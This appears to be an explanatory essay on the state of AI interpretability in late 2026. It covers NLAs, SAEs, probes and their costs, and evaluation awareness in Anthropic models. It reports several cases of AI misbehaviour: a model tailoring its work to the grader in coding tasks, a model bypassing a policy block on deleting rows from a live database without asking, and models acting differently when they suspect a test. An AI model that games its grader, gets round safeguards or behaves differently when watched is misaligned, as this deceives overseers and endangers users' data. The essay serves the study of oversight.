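Anthropic's most careful investigation asked whether a version of Mythos 5 represented the grader that scored its work during training. For each transcript, researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens and had Claude judge the explanations. Most of the awareness was a harmless assumption that someone would grade the work. In some cases the explanations described the model tailoring its work to the grader, almost always in coding tasks that Anthropic had already classed as easy to exploit. A second method, which compared activations with directions derived from pairs of prompts, gave broadly similar results. SAEs failed to measure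 grader awareness, and a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer transcripts than the NLA did.

When the researchers steered the model away from grader awareness, it pointed out its good conduct less often and earned less reward for its behaviour. The representation therefore affected what the model wrote, though mainly its style. Coding transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of the model showed little grader awareness. They provide the fairer comparison that the earlier figures lacked, although they concern awareness of graders, not of safety tests.

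Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists six recurring themes in the NLA's explanations, including graders, invented facts and permission the user never gave. In one example, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows from a company's live database. The model used a workaround without asking, and the explanations from just before suggested that the user had already approved. But Anthropic ran this analysis largely on an early snapshot of the model, and only on transcripts its behavioural monitoring had already flagged. The results can help explain known misbehaviour, but they can't show whether the NLA would have found anything the monitoring had missed.

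The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) relays that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 16% and 26%, which counted any sign of suspicion.

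cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The answer matters a great deal. If the model refuses to do something harmful because it suspects a test, the audits understate the danger. If it only chooses between two harmless options, the 43% is much less worrying.

None of these investigations is a survey of what a model has stored. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic relies on automated question sets, trials in which people attempt tasks with the model's help, and testing by outside experts. It tests for bias with political prompts and a standard set of questions. So even a company with full access to its models and a large interpretability team still looks for dangerous knowledge and stereotypes mostly by testing a model's behavior, not by inspecting its internals.

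### How much weight the findings carry

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from all the company's models together. Its argument about misaligned models, meaning models with harmful aims or habits, consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that they are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive fault that nobody has noticed. None of the eight is about interpretability. Evidence from inside the models would presumably count towards the alignment assessment, which is one of four supports for the claim about unnoticed faults. The other three are experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models.

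In a February 2026 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic listed interpretability work as "exploratory", alongside tests of the model's reliability, its ability to commit sabotage and the honesty of its written reasoning. Similarly, in the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic gives four reasons for trusting its tests even though the model often recognises them, and only one relies on white-box tools. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, its behaviour generally changed little. The other reasons are that Anthropic has realistic data from internal use, that earlier models behaved after release much as expected from the tests, and that a real emergency might also look like a test to the model.

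Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 repeats the overall rating of "low" for catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with that rating for the November model but describes Anthropic's risk assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz also asks what result in the biology tests would have triggered a higher risk category. The same question applies to readings from inside a model, since 43% could be acceptable or alarming depending on a limit that someone would have to set in advance.

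### Probes in live traffic

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published comparable lists of findings from inside their models before release. OpenAI has, however, used SAEs in research. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), its researchers trained GPT-4o on bad answers in narrow areas and saw it misbehave in unrelated ones. Using an SAE, they found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly influenced this behaviour.

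Google DeepMind's clearest record of practical use is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues used probes to try to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probes performed badly when moved from short texts to long ones, so they designed new types and trained them on more varied data. They got the best accuracy at a low cost by combining probes with a language model that also judged requests. This work informed the probes that Google runs in public versions of Gemini.

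Anthropic describes its system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to more compute-intensive ones. Linear probes on the model's activations reduce the computation required and make the system harder to fool. The system needs a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that reads every exchange, and it refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

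The share of harmless exchanges that the system wrongly refuses can't be much higher than 0.05%, but most refusals may still be mistakes. The system would refuse 5,000 out of ten million exchanges. If 100 of those ten million were real attempts to get help with a weapon and the system caught them all, 98% of the refusals would be wrong. The rate of missed attacks is harder to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that succeed unnoticed. Anthropic had testers attack the system for more than 1,700 hours, which gives some idea of how hard it is to beat.

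A probe takes little compute because it only multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. In a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, with 8,192 numbers per token, this takes about 16,000 operations per token. Running the model takes about 140 billion, or two per parameter, so the probe adds roughly a ten-millionth to the computation.

Probing live traffic is also easier than surveying stored knowledge, because the developer knows which topic to look for and can train the probe on labelled examples. When a user asks about nerve agents, the question activates much of what the model knows about them, and the model has to compute those activations anyway. In a survey, somebody must find a text to bring out each item and work out what the resulting activations mean, and nobody can tell when the list is complete.

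### What each method costs

Developers rarely publish how much computing power and storage inspection takes. An exception is Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemma Scope, its collection of SAEs for models much smaller than most commercial ones. Training the SAEs took more than 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of activations.

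Large SAEs also take a lot of storage and computation. An SAE for a single layer of the 70-billion-parameter model above would contain about 560 billion numbers if it had 34 million features, as many as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. At 16 bits each, those numbers would take up 1.1 terabytes, eight times as much as the model. Calculating every feature's strength would take about four times as much computation per token as running the model.

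The Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes more likely, takes much less computation. Building it requires one backward pass through the network for each of the 8,192 outputs, and each pass takes about as much computation as reading the text. With 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, this is equivalent to reading about a billion tokens. Ranking the whole vocabulary at one layer then adds about 1.6% to the computation needed to run the model, so ranking it at all 80 layers would more than double the total. Checking only 1,000 words, which someone has to choose, adds about 0.01% per layer.

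The cost of describing neurons depends on how thorough the descriptions are. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with a positive and a negative pole, or about 3.3 million poles. If a language model reads 5,000 tokens of examples for each pole, it reads about 16 billion tokens, which costs around $16,000 at $1 per million tokens. Having an agent run experiments on every pole would cost about $3.3 million at $1 per pole.

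The table combines published figures with these estimates. Unless a row names another model, the estimates are for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Cost of setting it up | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for one topic | Labelled examples and very little computing | About a ten-millionth of the model's own work |
| SAE | Gemma Scope: over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and 20 pebibytes of saved activations | About four times the model's own work, for 34 million features in one layer |
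| Jacobian lens | Equivalent to reading a billion tokens | 1.6% of the model's own work per layer, or 0.01% for 1,000 chosen words |
| NLA | Reinforcement learning on two copies of the model | Hundreds of generated tokens per activation |
| Neuron descriptions | $16,000 to $3.3 million for Qwen3-32B | Almost nothing to look up a description |
| CHIVE | No tool to train | $1 to $2 per investigation |

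CHIVE is Karvonen and colleagues' method of editing a prompt and counting how the answers change. Because it needs no activations, a thousand investigations would cost $1,000 to $2,000, and the method would also work on a closed model.

NLAs are the most expensive to use on long texts. If an NLA writes 300 tokens per activation, one layer of a million-token transcript requires

300 × 1,000,000 = 300 million tokens.

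At 100 tokens per second, one copy of the NLA would take about 35 days. Anthropic says it is impractical to apply NLAs to every token of a long transcript or to use them for large-scale monitoring during training.

Researchers therefore sample tokens. With 50 per transcript, as in the study of grader awareness, the NLA writes only about 15,000 tokens, but the sample can miss a state that appears only briefly. If the relevant state appears at 2% of the tokens, the chance of missing it with 50 random tokens is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If it appears at one token in a thousand, the chance is 95%. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used probes, which take little compute, to choose where to apply the NLA. This makes better use of the money, but the NLA is then applied mostly where a probe has already detected something.

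### Who can look inside

Developers have the weights, the training data and every earlier version of the model. People who download an open model have the weights and, for some models, published SAEs or NLAs. They usually lack the training data, so they could not have confirmed the cause of the Russian replies as Anthropic did.

Outside auditors of closed models often have less access than someone studying an open model. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested the abilities of Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API over ten business days. It did not assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and could read all of its written reasoning. The institute warned that models may be able to act on a suspicion of being tested without writing it down, so good results might not reflect behaviour in real use.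 Access to activations would have given the institute at least some evidence about such unwritten suspicions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.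 If METR examines a model's activations under similar terms, the public may have to accept its conclusions without seeing the readings that support them.

Regulators would also need to decide what to ask for. In April 2025, Amodei argued against making companies inspect their models, because it was not clear what such a law should require. He preferred a duty to disclose safety practices, including how a company uses interpretability before release. The system cards now provide some of this information, but a regulator who reads that an NLA found six themes still can't tell how many it missed.

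### The goal for 2027

Amodei's long-term hope is a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. In the same essay, he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

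With 2027 less than a month away, Anthropic is well short of that goal. It has made real progress in routine use. It ran probes on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's post-training, and it has an NLA that can suggest causes in plain English. But in the auditing game with a hidden objective, agents with an NLA and no access to training data won at most 15% of the time. Nobody can say what share of a commercial model's problems the tools detect, because the number of undetected problems is unknown. Anthropic has about 13 months left if "by 2027" means the end of that year, but its interpretability team has turned to narrower goals.

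Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither inspection nor outside testing is likely to show with high confidence that an advanced model is not deceiving people. The tools make errors, and failing to find deception does not rule it out. Nanda still supports inspection as one safeguard among several, because an imperfect method can catch some of what the others miss.

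How much inspection adds to outside tests depends on whether the two miss the same faults. Suppose outside tests catch 80% of serious faults and inspection catches 15%. If their misses are independent, 17% of faults escape both, compared with 20% for outside tests alone. If inspection caught 60%, the share would fall to 8%. But if inspectors look only at transcripts that outside monitoring has already flagged, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, they can't catch faults that never trigger a flag, and the share stays at 20%. For most of Mythos 5's post-training, the probes ran on every transcript, so they could in principle catch such faults if someone had built a probe for them.
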